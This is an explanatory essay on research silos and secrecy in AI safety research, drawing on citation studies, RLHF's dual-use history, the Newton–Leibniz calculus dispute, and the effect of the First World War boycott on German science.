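# What siloed research traditions suggest about secrecy and fragmentation in AI safety research

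## What is a research silo, and in what sense is AI safety research divided into them?

A research silo is a community that exchanges few results with others working on the same or a related problem. British and continental mathematicians became isolated from each other after a quarrel over who had invented calculus, wartime governments have kept physics and cryptography research from civilian researchers, and specialists in neighbouring fields often fail to read each other's work because they use different words. Competing companies do much of the research on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by accident or through misuse, and they publish only part of it. Older silos are one of the few sources of evidence on what harm this arrangement might do and what it might protect.

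The word "silo" comes from management. *The myth of the organisational silo* (2024), an essay from the British higher education think tank HEPI, traces it to the consultant Phil Ensor, who in 1988 described companies where orders ran from the top down and divisions hardly communicated. The essay cautions against the metaphor because it treats an organisation as a living body and the silo as its disease. The caution is fair, since a boundary between two groups may do no damage.

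Scholars who study citations have a narrower sense that they can measure. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, group papers into research areas by who cites whom, ignoring official disciplines. For any two areas they count the citations that link them and divide by the number of links that could exist:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\text{citations linking area } i \text{ to area } j}{|C_i| \cdot |C_j|}$$

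Here $|C_i|$ is the number of papers in area $i$. Cunningham and Greene call an area a "knowledge silo" if it has minimal transfer to or from the rest. They call a pair of areas a "knowledge gap" if the two cite each other much less than their similar content and shared neighbours would predict. A gap is more worrying than a silo, because a silo may have nothing useful to exchange with other areas. They tried the method on explainable AI, the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable to people, and found both silos and gaps.

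### Causes and outcomes

A silo can grow out of a priority dispute, secrecy, or incompatible notation or vocabulary. A priority dispute is a quarrel over who made a discovery first. The results stay public, but loyalty and resentment discourage each side from using the other's. Under secrecy, a government, an employer or the researchers themselves keep the results within the group. Organisations often add compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information judged necessary for their task, so silos also form inside the secret programme. Incompatible notation or vocabulary can create a silo without hostility or rules, because researchers in nearby fields search for other terms or cannot follow the symbols, even though the papers are public.

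These causes call for different remedies. Publication ends a silo created by secrecy, but it doesn't help when researchers are divided by vocabulary. One cause can also lead to another. A quarrel can turn the choice of notation into a sign of loyalty, and a secret project tends to develop its own jargon.

Biology offers an example of silos that don't involve secrecy. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) examines citations among biologists who all simulate many individual cells, animals or people. A large subfield will often cite itself by chance, so the paper compares the real citations with a baseline made by shuffling the subfield labels among papers from the same year a thousand times. With shuffled labels, ecology papers would direct between 58% and 65% of their citations to ecology, and cancer papers between 2% and 5% to cancer research.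 The real shares were far higher in every subfield. Citation counts don't show whether vocabulary, separate journals or different questions kept these biologists apart.

The effects of isolation also vary. A community *falls behind* when it becomes less able than outsiders to make progress on the same problem. It *diverges* when both sides advance but towards different questions and standards, so that their results become hard to combine even though neither side is ahead. It *duplicates work* when people on both sides spend effort on the same result. Independent discovery of the same thing, which historians call multiple discovery, has some value as a check on the result. A group may also *successfully withhold* a finding, so that a rival goes without it for long enough to matter. Withholding is the only one of these four effects that anyone intends, and a secret programme can achieve it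 while falling behind in other respects.

Science can contain silos without becoming steadily more fragmented. *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References* (2019) repeats the common worry that fragmentation leads to needless parallel discoveries, but it reports that the number of citation steps between papers fell for almost all pairs of subdisciplines, even as science grew.

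### Who does AI safety research, and how findings travel

Four kinds of organisation do most AI safety research. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the other researchers work at universities and nonprofits, and since 2023 several governments have set up their own institutes. Researchers across these organisations know each other. The participant list in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes staff from the three labs, Shanghai AI Lab, the Montreal institute Mila, nonprofits such as SaferAI, and government bodies from Britain, the European Union, South Korea and China, although attendance is little evidence of how much anyone shared.

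These organisations share findings in several ways, and peer-reviewed journals are a minor one. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that safety research often appears first in preprints and that excluding them may miss important contributions. Companies also publish system cards, which are reports released with a model that describe its tests and known risks. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations with access to a company's models or records, publish their own assessments. Much discussion takes place in forum posts, and some never becomes public. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* maps the field from papers and blog posts, and says it leaves out "gdoc samizdat", meaning drafts shared privately as Google documents.

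Researchers also carry findings between organizations when they change jobs. Jan Leike is listed under DeepMind on a 2017 alignment paper and as an OpenAI team lead on its 2022 successor. Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had left OpenAI by the time it came out, Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The universities wrote about twice as many as the companies, 795 against 383. Yet after adjustment for each institution's share of the authors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship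 between the two groups, though experts constantly move from one to the other. So university researchers read and cite what the companies publish, and the two groups are hardly silos with respect to published work. They are divided by what remains unpublished, including user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

AI safety is divided much more sharply from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Removing the 200 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations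 within one community to 89.7%.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked at content instead. The researchers collected 3,555 papers and were able to retrieve the full text of 3,536. They had a language model score each of these on how far it engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. The model placed 95.4% under "disengagement" and only 59 papers under "critical bridging". The researchers warn that fields which merely coexist may rediscover each other's concepts without noticing.

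Both results should be discounted somewhat. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they give the lowest engagement score to a paper that never mentions the other field, which is normal for a technical paper on a topic like robustness. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Computer scientists also favor their own community where there is no ideological dispute. According to *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random.

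A larger limitation is that citation and co-authorship data cover only published work, so a result that a company never released cannot show up as a missing citation. These studies are therefore fair evidence about separate communities and vocabularies, but almost no evidence about secrecy.

### Why safety and capabilities research are hard to separate

The same result can belong to both safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. This makes it hard to share safety research freely while keeping capabilities research confidential. The standard example of such a result is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

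Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the problem that many goals are hard to write down as a formula, and they tied this to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Their solution was to let people judge. A person watches two clips of a system's behaviour, one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores that it gives to the two clips, then

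$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen by a person, and an option that leads by one point has a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the human choices while also adjusting the system to earn high scores. With about an hour of human judgement, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without a hand-written reward formula. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, two rival labs, published this alignment research jointly.

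Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, applied the method to the company's large language model, GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. The team trained GPT-3 first to imitate the answers and then to score well with a reward model built from the rankings. People preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to the full-size GPT-3. On one standard test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so the same training had made the model both better behaved and much more useful.

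ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, and credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasts ChatGPT's worldwide success with Galactica, a Meta chatbot built on the same basic technology. Meta had released Galactica two weeks earlier and withdrew it after complaints that it made up historical events. This contrast is weak evidence for the power of RLHF, because ChatGPT was also free and conversational, and the two products differed in many ways. The InstructGPT comparison is better evidence because the models shared an architecture and differed only in their training on human data, although that training included imitation as well as RLHF.

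RLHF is thus a dual-use result, one that serves both protective and harmful or risky purposes. Someone who sorted research by its aim would have filed the 2017 paper under alignment and published it. Its effects would place it under capabilities, but that is clear only in hindsight, since the evidence in 2017 came from Atari games and simulated robots. Other safety results carry a more direct information hazard, a risk from spreading true information.

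### How far a historical case can support a lesson

Famous failures are over-represented in any collection of cases. Historians have written a lot about the calculus dispute, but they rarely write about two groups that ignored each other for twenty years and both did well. Suppose that 10 of 100 research silos ended badly, and that historians wrote about eight of those and five of the other 90. Their readers would find failure in eight of the thirteen cases, or about 60%, when the true rate was 10%.

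Researchers also cannot observe how a field would have developed without the silo. A country's mathematicians may have fallen behind because of poor universities or few paid posts rather than isolation. The best remedy is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, so that researchers can measure its effect. For example, a war might cut one group of scientists off from foreign journals but spare a similar group. Few of the well-known cases offer such a comparison.

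Secrecy also biases the historical record. When a group successfully keeps a finding from a rival, historians may see no sign of it, whereas leaks, spying and independent rediscoveries leave documents, so known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it was. The record can just as easily miss the harm secrecy did, since nothing records the error an outsider would have caught had the result been public. A well-documented case can still show that something is possible, for instance that published work can fail to reach researchers who use a different notation, but it can't show how often that happens.

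AI differs from the historical cases in three further ways, most obviously in speed. From the 2017 paper to the end of 2026, RLHF for large neural networks has a history of less than ten years, which is a short interval in the history of mathematics. The kind of harm that silos caused over generations may not have time to develop in AI. But a one-year delay, which was trivial for calculus, could span several generations of models.

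A few companies also hold most of the leading models. An isolated mathematician could in principle rediscover a theorem with pen and paper, but a university group cannot rediscover a fault in a model it has no access to. Researchers outside these companies are therefore more likely to fall behind than to duplicate the work. However, only a few companies would need to sign an agreement to share.

Staff mobility reduces both secrecy and isolation. Researchers who change employers take with them methods, habits and a memory of what failed, even if none of it was published. This makes silos between AI companies harder to sustain than many historical ones, such as those between wartime enemies, whose scientists could rarely change sides, at least where people can move freely. But movement between American companies does little to spread this knowledge to a laboratory in Shanghai.

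## Did the calculus dispute make British mathematics fall behind?

British mathematicians fell behind those on the Continent in the eighteenth century, but they began to lose ground only in the 1740s, a generation after Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus. The quarrel probably did some harm, though probably less than the way Britain taught and paid its mathematicians.

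In the usual account, the quarrel is mostly to blame. Newton marked a rate of change with a dot over a letter, while Leibniz used the letter d. British mathematicians, in this account, kept the dots out of loyalty and fell behind for a century. In *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, the historian Guicciardini quotes a typical version by Morris Kline, who blamed "excessive reverence" for Newton's geometrical work and enmity towards the Continent. Kline thought the British contributions trivial compared with Continental work. The story still circulates in places such as the publisher's description of a 2013 reissue of Babbage and Herschel's *Memoirs of the Analytical Society*, which says British mathematics was "stuck in a rut for a hundred years" by the end of the eighteenth century.

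### From unpublished notes to open accusation

Newton's own reticence had kept his methods from most of Europe long before the dispute began. He worked out his version of calculus in the mid-1660s but didn't publish it, though he let a small circle of friends and correspondents see some of the results. He wrote a short account in 1669, which was printed in 1711, and a full treatise soon afterwards, which was printed in 1736. By then, as Guicciardini notes, the treatise was useful only for teaching. A third tract, which Newton first drafted in the early 1690s, came out in 1704.

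Leibniz developed his calculus independently while living in Paris between 1672 and 1676. Newton sent him two long letters in 1676, mostly about infinite series, and Leibniz published his rules in 1684 in the *Acta Eruditorum*, a Leipzig journal. Guicciardini (2017), in *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730*, reports that historians now agree that Newton discovered the calculus first and Leibniz published first. They are less sure that the two men discovered the same thing, because their methods differ in basic concepts and rules.

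For more than twenty years, some British mathematicians happily used Leibniz's version of the calculus because it was the one they could read in print. John Craig used Leibniz's notation in a treatise in 1685 and was still using it in the Royal Society's journal in 1708. David Gregory, professor of astronomy at Oxford and a devoted follower of Newton, based much of his research on papers by Leibniz's Swiss allies, the brothers Jacob and Johann Bernoulli.

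Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a friend of Newton's, accused Leibniz of plagiarism in 1699, but the Royal Society calmed the dispute. A more lasting accusation came in 1708, when John Keill, a Scottish mathematician at Oxford, wrote in the Society's journal that Leibniz had published Newton's method "having changed the name and the symbolism". Leibniz, a fellow of the Society, demanded protection from Keill in December 1711.

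The Society appointed a committee on 6 March 1712, and Newton, the Society's president, secretly guided its work. Manuscripts show that he wrote the report's preface, chose the extracts from old letters and added the hostile footnotes. The committee drafted the report within about fifty days. It declared Newton the "first inventor", called Leibniz's method "one and the same" apart from its name and notation, and strongly suggested that Leibniz had learned enough from English letters to pass the discovery off as his own. The Society gave away copies early in 1713. Two years later Newton published an anonymous review of the report.

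Leibniz's side behaved little better. In July 1713 he circulated an unsigned sheet quoting a "leading mathematician" it described as unbiased, who was Johann Bernoulli. Leibniz died in 1716, but Bernoulli and the younger British mathematicians continued the dispute.

The hostility made the two sides read each other closely, at least at first. Bernoulli searched Newton's *Principia*, the 1687 book on motion and gravity, for mistakes and found one in its treatment of a projectile moving through a resisting fluid. His nephew Nicolaus told Newton about it in London in September 1712, and Newton corrected it in the 1713 edition. The dispute also gave Newton's supporters a reason to print his early tracts, where Continental readers first encountered his calculus in full.

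The two sides also challenged each other with mathematical problems. In 1715 Leibniz, wanting to "feel the pulse of our English analysts", asked them to find the curves that cross every member of a given family of curves at right angles. That problem calls for an early form of partial differentiation, which finds how a quantity that depends on several others changes when only one of them varies. British mathematicians largely left the technique alone until Edward Waring took it up in the second half of the century. Keill and his ally Brook Taylor issued their own challenges in 1717 and 1718, including one about the path of a projectile slowed by air. Johann and Nicolaus Bernoulli solved that problem, but the challengers had no solution of their own.

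### What each notation could do

For the simplest problems the notation made no difference. Take $y = x^2$. Newton imagined $x$ and $y$ changing with time, and he wrote their rates of change, which he called fluxions, as $\dot x$ and $\dot y$. Leibniz wrote $dx$ and $dy$ for tiny differences in $x$ and $y$. They would have written

$$\dot y = 2x\,\dot x \qquad \text{and} \qquad dy = 2x\,dx$$

Dividing gives the same slope both ways: $\dot y/\dot x = dy/dx = 2x$. Physicists still use dots for rates of change in time.

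A function of two variables is harder on the dots. If $z = x^2y$, then

$$\dot z = 2xy\,\dot x + x^2\,\dot y$$

This is correct, but $\dot z$ lumps together the change due to $x$ and the change due to $y$. The modern descendant of Leibniz's notation gives each part its own name:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = 2xy, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial y} = x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial x\,\partial y} = 2x$$

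Someone using dot notation can find the first of these by setting $\dot y$ to zero and dividing by $\dot x$, but has no compact way to write it.

Grattan-Guinness (1979) points out in *Babbage's Mathematics in its Time* that Newton did have a notation for a close relative of partial derivatives. He put dots at the side of a letter. This would have been awkward with many variables, because a letter has few sides. But Grattan-Guinness doubts that it would have been worse than the "zoo" of symbols that Leibniz's followers invented for the same purpose. The tidy notation above became standard later. Continental mathematicians arrived at good symbols for partial derivatives after working with them for a long time, so the notation was partly a result of their lead.

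The clearest advantage of the d's was that they can separate an operation from the quantity it acts on. Charles Babbage, who later designed calculating machines, complained that dots cannot do this. Removing the $y$ from $\dot y$ leaves only a dot, which nobody can multiply or raise to a power. But $dy/dx$ without the $y$ is $d/dx$, an instruction to differentiate whatever comes next. If we call that instruction $D$, then $D^2$ means "differentiate twice".

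Now take the theorem that Taylor published in 1715, which gives the value of a function at $x+h$ from its derivatives at $x$:

$$f(x+h) = f(x) + hDf(x) + \frac{h^2}{2!}D^2f(x) + \cdots = \left(1 + hD + \frac{h^2D^2}{2!} + \cdots\right)f(x)$$

The bracket has the same pattern as the series for the exponential function, $e^u = 1 + u + u^2/2! + \cdots$, with $hD$ in place of $u$. For any function that equals its Taylor series, therefore,

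$$e^{hD}f(x) = f(x+h)$$

For $f(x) = x^2$, the first derivative is $2x$, the second is 2 and the rest are zero. The formula correctly gives $x^2 + 2xh + h^2 = (x+h)^2$.

This is more than shorthand, because the operations now obey algebra and lead to new results. Write $\Delta$ for the step from one entry in a table to the next, so that $\Delta f(x) = f(x+h) - f(x)$. Then $\Delta = e^{hD} - 1$, and solving for $hD$ gives

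$$hD = \ln(1+\Delta) = \Delta - \frac{\Delta^2}{2} + \frac{\Delta^3}{3} - \cdots$$

This rule finds a derivative from a table of values alone. For $x^2$, the first difference is $2xh + h^2$ and the second is $2h^2$. Subtracting half the second from the first leaves $2xh$, and dividing by $h$ gives the derivative, $2x$. Someone using Newton's dot notation could state and prove the same rule for any particular function, but would never have got the idea from the notation.

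So Babbage had a good point, but it cannot explain how Britain fell behind. The earliest work on this technique that Grattan-Guinness cites is a 1774 paper by Joseph-Louis Lagrange, and by then Britain had been losing ground for about thirty years. The other works he cites are a book by Louis Arbogast from 1800 and papers from the 1810s, one of which defends separating the differentiation from the function.

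### When Britain fell behind

Guicciardini (1989) argues in the *Conclusion* to his book on British calculus that the crisis was real but came later than people think. In the first four decades of the eighteenth century, mathematicians such as Roger Cotes, Taylor, James Stirling and Colin Maclaurin did original and important work with fluxions. The British began to lose ground in the 1740s, and in the middle of the century only Thomas Simpson and John Landen found anything new. Many of their colleagues soon saw the gap, but they took decades to close it.

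Maclaurin's *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742) is the best test of the claim that Newton's dot notation cut Britain off. Grabiner's *Was Newton's Calculus a Dead End?* (1997) showed that the treatise does not deserve its reputation as a long, unreadable work in the style of ancient geometry. The first of its two books is mostly geometrical, but the second uses algebraic methods much like those on the Continent and contains most of the new results. A French translation that kept the dots appeared in 1749. Guicciardini lists four leading mathematicians, Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler, Jean d'Alembert and Lagrange, among those who read and praised the treatise. Maclaurin's work on elliptic integrals inspired research by Euler and d'Alembert.

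Translators and commentators also routinely changed a work's notation. The French translator of an English textbook on fluxions replaced its dots with d's, and the Swedish astronomer Daniel Melanderhjelm wrote a long commentary on one of Newton's tracts entirely in Leibniz's notation.

What separated the two sides in these years was mostly a choice of problems. Newton's followers liked to solve equations with infinite series. Guicciardini gives the example

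$$\dot y = 1 - 3x + y + x^2 + xy, \qquad y = 0 \text{ when } x = 0$$

where $x$ flows at a steady rate of 1. Near $x=0$ the right-hand side is about 1, so $y$ is about $x$. Putting that back into the equation gives the better answer $y = x - x^2$, and another round gives $y = x - x^2 + x^3/3$. The method works for almost anything, but it describes the curve only near the starting point. The Bernoullis preferred exact formulas. For a hanging chain they found the curve that in modern notation is

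$$y = K + c\cosh\left(\frac{x-x_0}{c}\right)$$

which gives the shape of the whole chain at once.

Newton had good reasons for his choice, since he wanted to calculate the tides and the pull of the planets on one another, and those problems have no exact formula of this kind. Keill thought the Bernoullis' puzzles were trivial and explained nothing in nature. The two communities had diverged by this stage, but it would have been hard to tell which had chosen better.

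The Bernoullis and their pupils, above all Euler, used these trifles to build up the theory of differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. By the middle of the century, Clairaut, d'Alembert and Euler were applying that theory to the motion of the moon and the shape of the earth. Newton had left both problems unfinished, and British mathematicians were now behind on them.

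Another objection is that the idea of decline rests on the winners' taste. Guicciardini (2007), in *La época del punto*, traces it to reformers of the early nineteenth century, who wanted Britain to adopt French methods and so had good reason to describe the past as bleak. He also discusses the historian Joan Richards's argument that as mathematics moved away from geometry towards abstraction, geometrical work came to seem backward to people trained in the new style. Both points are reasons to trust the reformers' account somewhat less. But they don't explain away the gap, since British admirers of Newton cared as much about the moon's motion as anyone in Paris did.

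Guicciardini himself has kept some of the older view. In a 2024 talk, *Reconsidering the "decline of 18C British mathematics"*, he accepted that historians have thoroughly qualified the idea of decline. But he was struck that even the best recent histories mention very few British mathematicians active after 1750, and those only in passing.

### Notation, taste, teaching and pay

The dispute's main effect on notation was to make it a sign of which side a writer was on. Before 1708, Craig could use d's in a London journal without objection. When a Swedish physicist used them in the same journal in 1759, it was a rare event in Britain, according to Guicciardini. According to Dubbey's *The Analytical Society* (1978), Robert Woodhouse's *Principles of Analytical Calculation* (1803) was probably the first British book in over a century to use differential notation consistently. A student who learned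 only dots would find Euler and Lagrange harder to read, and might never try. Newcomers may face a similar difficulty today when fields use different vocabularies for the same ideas.

Anyone who wanted to learn Leibniz's notation could do so with little effort. Babbage taught it to himself from Woodhouse's book before he went to university. In his memoir, excerpted on the website The Net Advance of Physics, he recalled that he arrived able to work in Newton's dots, Leibniz's d's or Lagrange's dashes "with equal facility". If a self-taught teenager could do this, professional mathematicians could have too, if they had seen a reason to.

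Ireland offers a rough check on the notation theory. Craik (2016), in *Mathematical analysis and physical astronomy in Great Britain and Ireland, 1790-1831*, reports that the University of Dublin, then the country's only university, taught no calculus for a long time and went straight to the Continental version around 1812. Irish mathematics was weak even though the university had no attachment to Newton's dot notation. The comparison is loose, because Ireland was poorer and had close ties to Cambridge, but it suggests that something besides notation was wrong.

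A taste for geometry is a better explanation, though it applies mainly to the later period, since earlier mathematicians such as Cotes, Taylor and Stirling were skilled with symbols. By the end of the eighteenth century, British universities treated Euclid's geometry as the one rigorous branch of knowledge and distrusted algebra that lacked a geometrical meaning. John Robison, professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh, admired Lagrange's book on mechanics, which contained no diagrams, but objected that readers would manipulate symbols without any notion of what they stood for. The worry was reasonable, because mathematicians everywhere were then arguing about the foundations of calculus, but it also kept students away from the methods that were producing results.

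Cambridge's examinations reinforced this taste. The ablest students competed in the Mathematical Tripos, which tested Euclid, Newton's *Principia* and fluxions, and a high place almost guaranteed a college fellowship. When Babbage took a mathematical difficulty to his tutor, the tutor replied that it would not come up in the examination and was "of no sort of consequence" (Merz 1906). Woodhouse was teaching at Cambridge at the time, but the ordinary course still did not use the new notation.

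Pay may have mattered most. The academies of Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg had state support and gave mathematicians a living and colleagues. St Petersburg at various times employed Euler, Jacob Hermann and two of Johann Bernoulli's sons. Britain had nothing comparable. Craik explains that the Royal Society did not pay its fellows, many of whom were wealthy amateurs, and that it grew hostile to mathematics under Joseph Banks, a botanist who was its president from 1778 to 1820. Scottish professors earned so little that it made more sense for them to write encyclopaedia articles than an advanced treatise that few people would buy.

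Academies also brought together people who could teach one another. Integration, the part of calculus that works back from a rate of change to the quantity itself, had no general procedure and still has none. Guicciardini calls it a craft that people learned from Johann Bernoulli by visiting or writing to him and then practising his tricks. Several of the best mathematicians in Europe trained this way. Their published papers showed the solutions, but reading them couldn't replace that training.

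This helps to explain the odd position of Robison and his Edinburgh colleague John Playfair around 1800. Both knew the French work well and wrote about it with insight, and Playfair even taught some differential calculus. Yet Craik finds that neither could use the French methods in original research, and he considers them typical of most early British readers of French mathematics.

Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, because they acted together on a few dozen people, and one Euler can make a whole country look advanced. The wars with France from the 1790s hindered visits and the book trade, but they came half a century too late to have started the decline. The quarrel came thirty years too early to explain the decline fully, and it most likely contributed indirectly, by making British mathematicians less inclined to join the Bernoullis' circle of pupils and correspondents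 just as that circle became the best place in Europe to learn. The Cambridge examinations and the lack of paid posts then gave the next generation little reason to catch up.

### How the gap closed

The Analytical Society, a club of Cambridge undergraduates, long received the credit for bringing Continental calculus to Britain. Its surviving members encouraged that belief in their recollections. Craik shows that many people in Britain and Ireland took up Continental calculus before the Society did. Playfair and Woodhouse reviewed French books at length. In 1809 the *Philosophical Magazine* printed a translated review of Pierre-Simon Laplace's work on the motions of the planets, and James Ivory used differential notation in the Royal Society's journal. Ivory and William Wallace, both Scots, also prepared translations and summaries for another periodical in what Wallace later called "a revolutionary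 spirit".

These reformers worked far apart, and many had no paid mathematical post. Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock had the advantage of being where most English mathematicians trained. They and a few friends founded their society in 1811 or 1812 (historians disagree about the date). Babbage said he got the idea from a local quarrel over whether to distribute the Bible with or without explanatory notes. He wrote a parody proposing a society to spread the d's and condemn believers in "the heresy of Dots". In the preface to their *Memoirs* of 1813, he and Herschel wrote that Britain would have to re-import calculus "with nearly a century of foreign improvement".

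The founders understood that research papers alone would not change Cambridge. According to Fisch (1999), *The Making of Peacock's Treatise on Algebra*, they reasoned that the university would not change its teaching unless it changed its examinations, and could not change its examinations until students had a suitable book in English. They chose to translate a short French textbook by Silvestre Lacroix. The translation came out in 1816, late because Peacock insisted on adding more than a hundred pages of notes. A collection of worked examples followed in 1820.

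As undergraduates they had no say over the examination. Once Peacock had a college fellowship he could become an examiner, and in 1817 he set Tripos questions in Leibniz's notation. Students who wanted fellowships now had to learn it, so the incentive that had kept Continental methods out of Cambridge began to bring them in. The change was quick compared with the previous seventy years. According to Craik, a surge around 1830 made Cambridge a leading centre for mathematical physics and gave it a distinctive school of algebra, with a growing number of people who did mathematics for a living.

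## How much does research suffer when access to others' results is cut off?

Research that depends on other people's results declines when those results become hard to get. In the two studies with the clearest figures, it fell by between a fifth and a third. Both studies use natural experiments, which make it easier to separate the effects of isolation from those of other causes than in the calculus dispute.

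The usual method is called difference-in-differences. An economist finds two groups of researchers who live through the same upheaval, only one of which loses access to results it relies on, and compares how much each group's output changes:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the average output of the group that loses access, and $B$ is the average output of the group that keeps it. Suppose each group publishes 10 papers a year before a war, and during the war group A publishes 6 a year and group B publishes 8. The effect is $(6-10)-(8-10) = -2$. Group A lost four papers a year, and the calculation attributes two of them to the war in general and two to the loss of access.

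The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if both had kept their access. Nobody can observe whether that is true, but it is more plausible if the groups followed similar trends beforehand. The method also measures only group A's loss relative to group B. If group B's papers took the journal space that group A's would have filled, the formula would add B's gain to A's loss.

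### The First World War and the boycott of German science

World War I split the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists punished German and Austrian scientists for helping the war effort by shutting them out of most international meetings, a boycott that ended only in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this episode to measure what scientists lose when they can't follow the best work abroad.

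Old library stamps record how long journals took to arrive. Before the First World War, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Personal contact suffered as well. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924.

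Iaria and colleagues examined papers from 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930 to see whether scientists still used each other's work. They sorted each paper's references to research from the preceding five years into work from home, from other countries in the same camp, and from the enemy camp. After 1914, the enemy camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they report as a decline of about 85%.

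That percentage is based on the gap between the home and enemy shares of references, so it shouldn't be read as the fall in the enemy share alone. When an American chemist replaces a German reference with an American one, the enemy share falls and the home share rises, so the gap widens by twice as much as either share changes. For the top 1% of papers, the same calculation gives a decline of 131%, but a share can't fall by more than 100%. Because the three shares add up to one, the enemy share can be calculated from the published estimates. It fell by about half, from about 26% of recent references before the war to about 13% on average afterwards, with a low of about 7% around the end of the war.

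Citations to enemy research may have fallen because scientists did not know about it or because they refused to cite it. Iaria and colleagues separated the two explanations by looking at citations to prewar work, which scientists on both sides had already had the chance to read. A French physicist who refused on principle to cite Germans should have stopped citing their papers from 1912 as well as those from 1917, but citations to prewar enemy research did not dip after 1914. Ignorance is therefore the better explanation, although some scientists may still have refused, since an author can omit a recent paper more easily than a classic that everyone in the field expects to see. Excluding chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused particular resentment, made little difference to the results. Scientists in neutral countries went on citing foreign work as before.

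The two camps also began to work on different things. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles with latent semantic analysis, a technique that learns which words tend to appear together, so that a title about a "manifold" counts as close to one about "topology". For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from each camp. After 1914, similarity to enemy titles fell by about 0.5 standard deviations relative to similarity to home titles, a moderate shift compared with the usual spread between papers. It recovered only around 1930. The database gives all the titles in English, so the two camps were probably not just using different words for the same research. Such divergence does no damage by itself, and in some models of science it helps.

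### What the cut-off scientists stopped producing

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on enemy research to very different degrees. Their main example is American biochemists and biologists. Before the war, German scientists led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of American biochemists' citations to top research went to work from the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6%, because much of the best biology came from the United States and Britain. Both groups went through the war in the same country, but the biochemists lost access to far more of the research they had been reading.

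The estimates imply that after 1914, American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year in leading journals than they would have if they had fared like the biologists. This is about 0.15 papers each, since the average scientist in the data published only one paper in these journals every four years. The 30% is a prediction for fields with these levels of dependence on enemy research, based on data from 8,734 university scientists in many fields and countries. For physicists in Italy, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, the same estimates imply a loss of 55%.

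Access to the very best work mattered most. Iaria and colleagues ranked papers by how often they have been cited to date. For the same degree of dependence, scientists who had relied on the top 1% of enemy papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Major discoveries were also affected. Scientists in fields that depended heavily on enemy research had only about a one in a thousand chance each year of publishing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, and the estimated effect was large enough to eliminate that chance. The sample included only 234 nominees, so this estimate is less certain than the one for papers.

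To try to rule out the war's other effects on research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same camp, allowed for each country's war deaths, and checked more than 6,500 obituaries to see whether scientists who had relied on foreign research were more likely to die. None of this changed the result much. Before 1914, the fields that depended on research from enemy countries had been gaining on the others, so if anything the comparison understates their loss.

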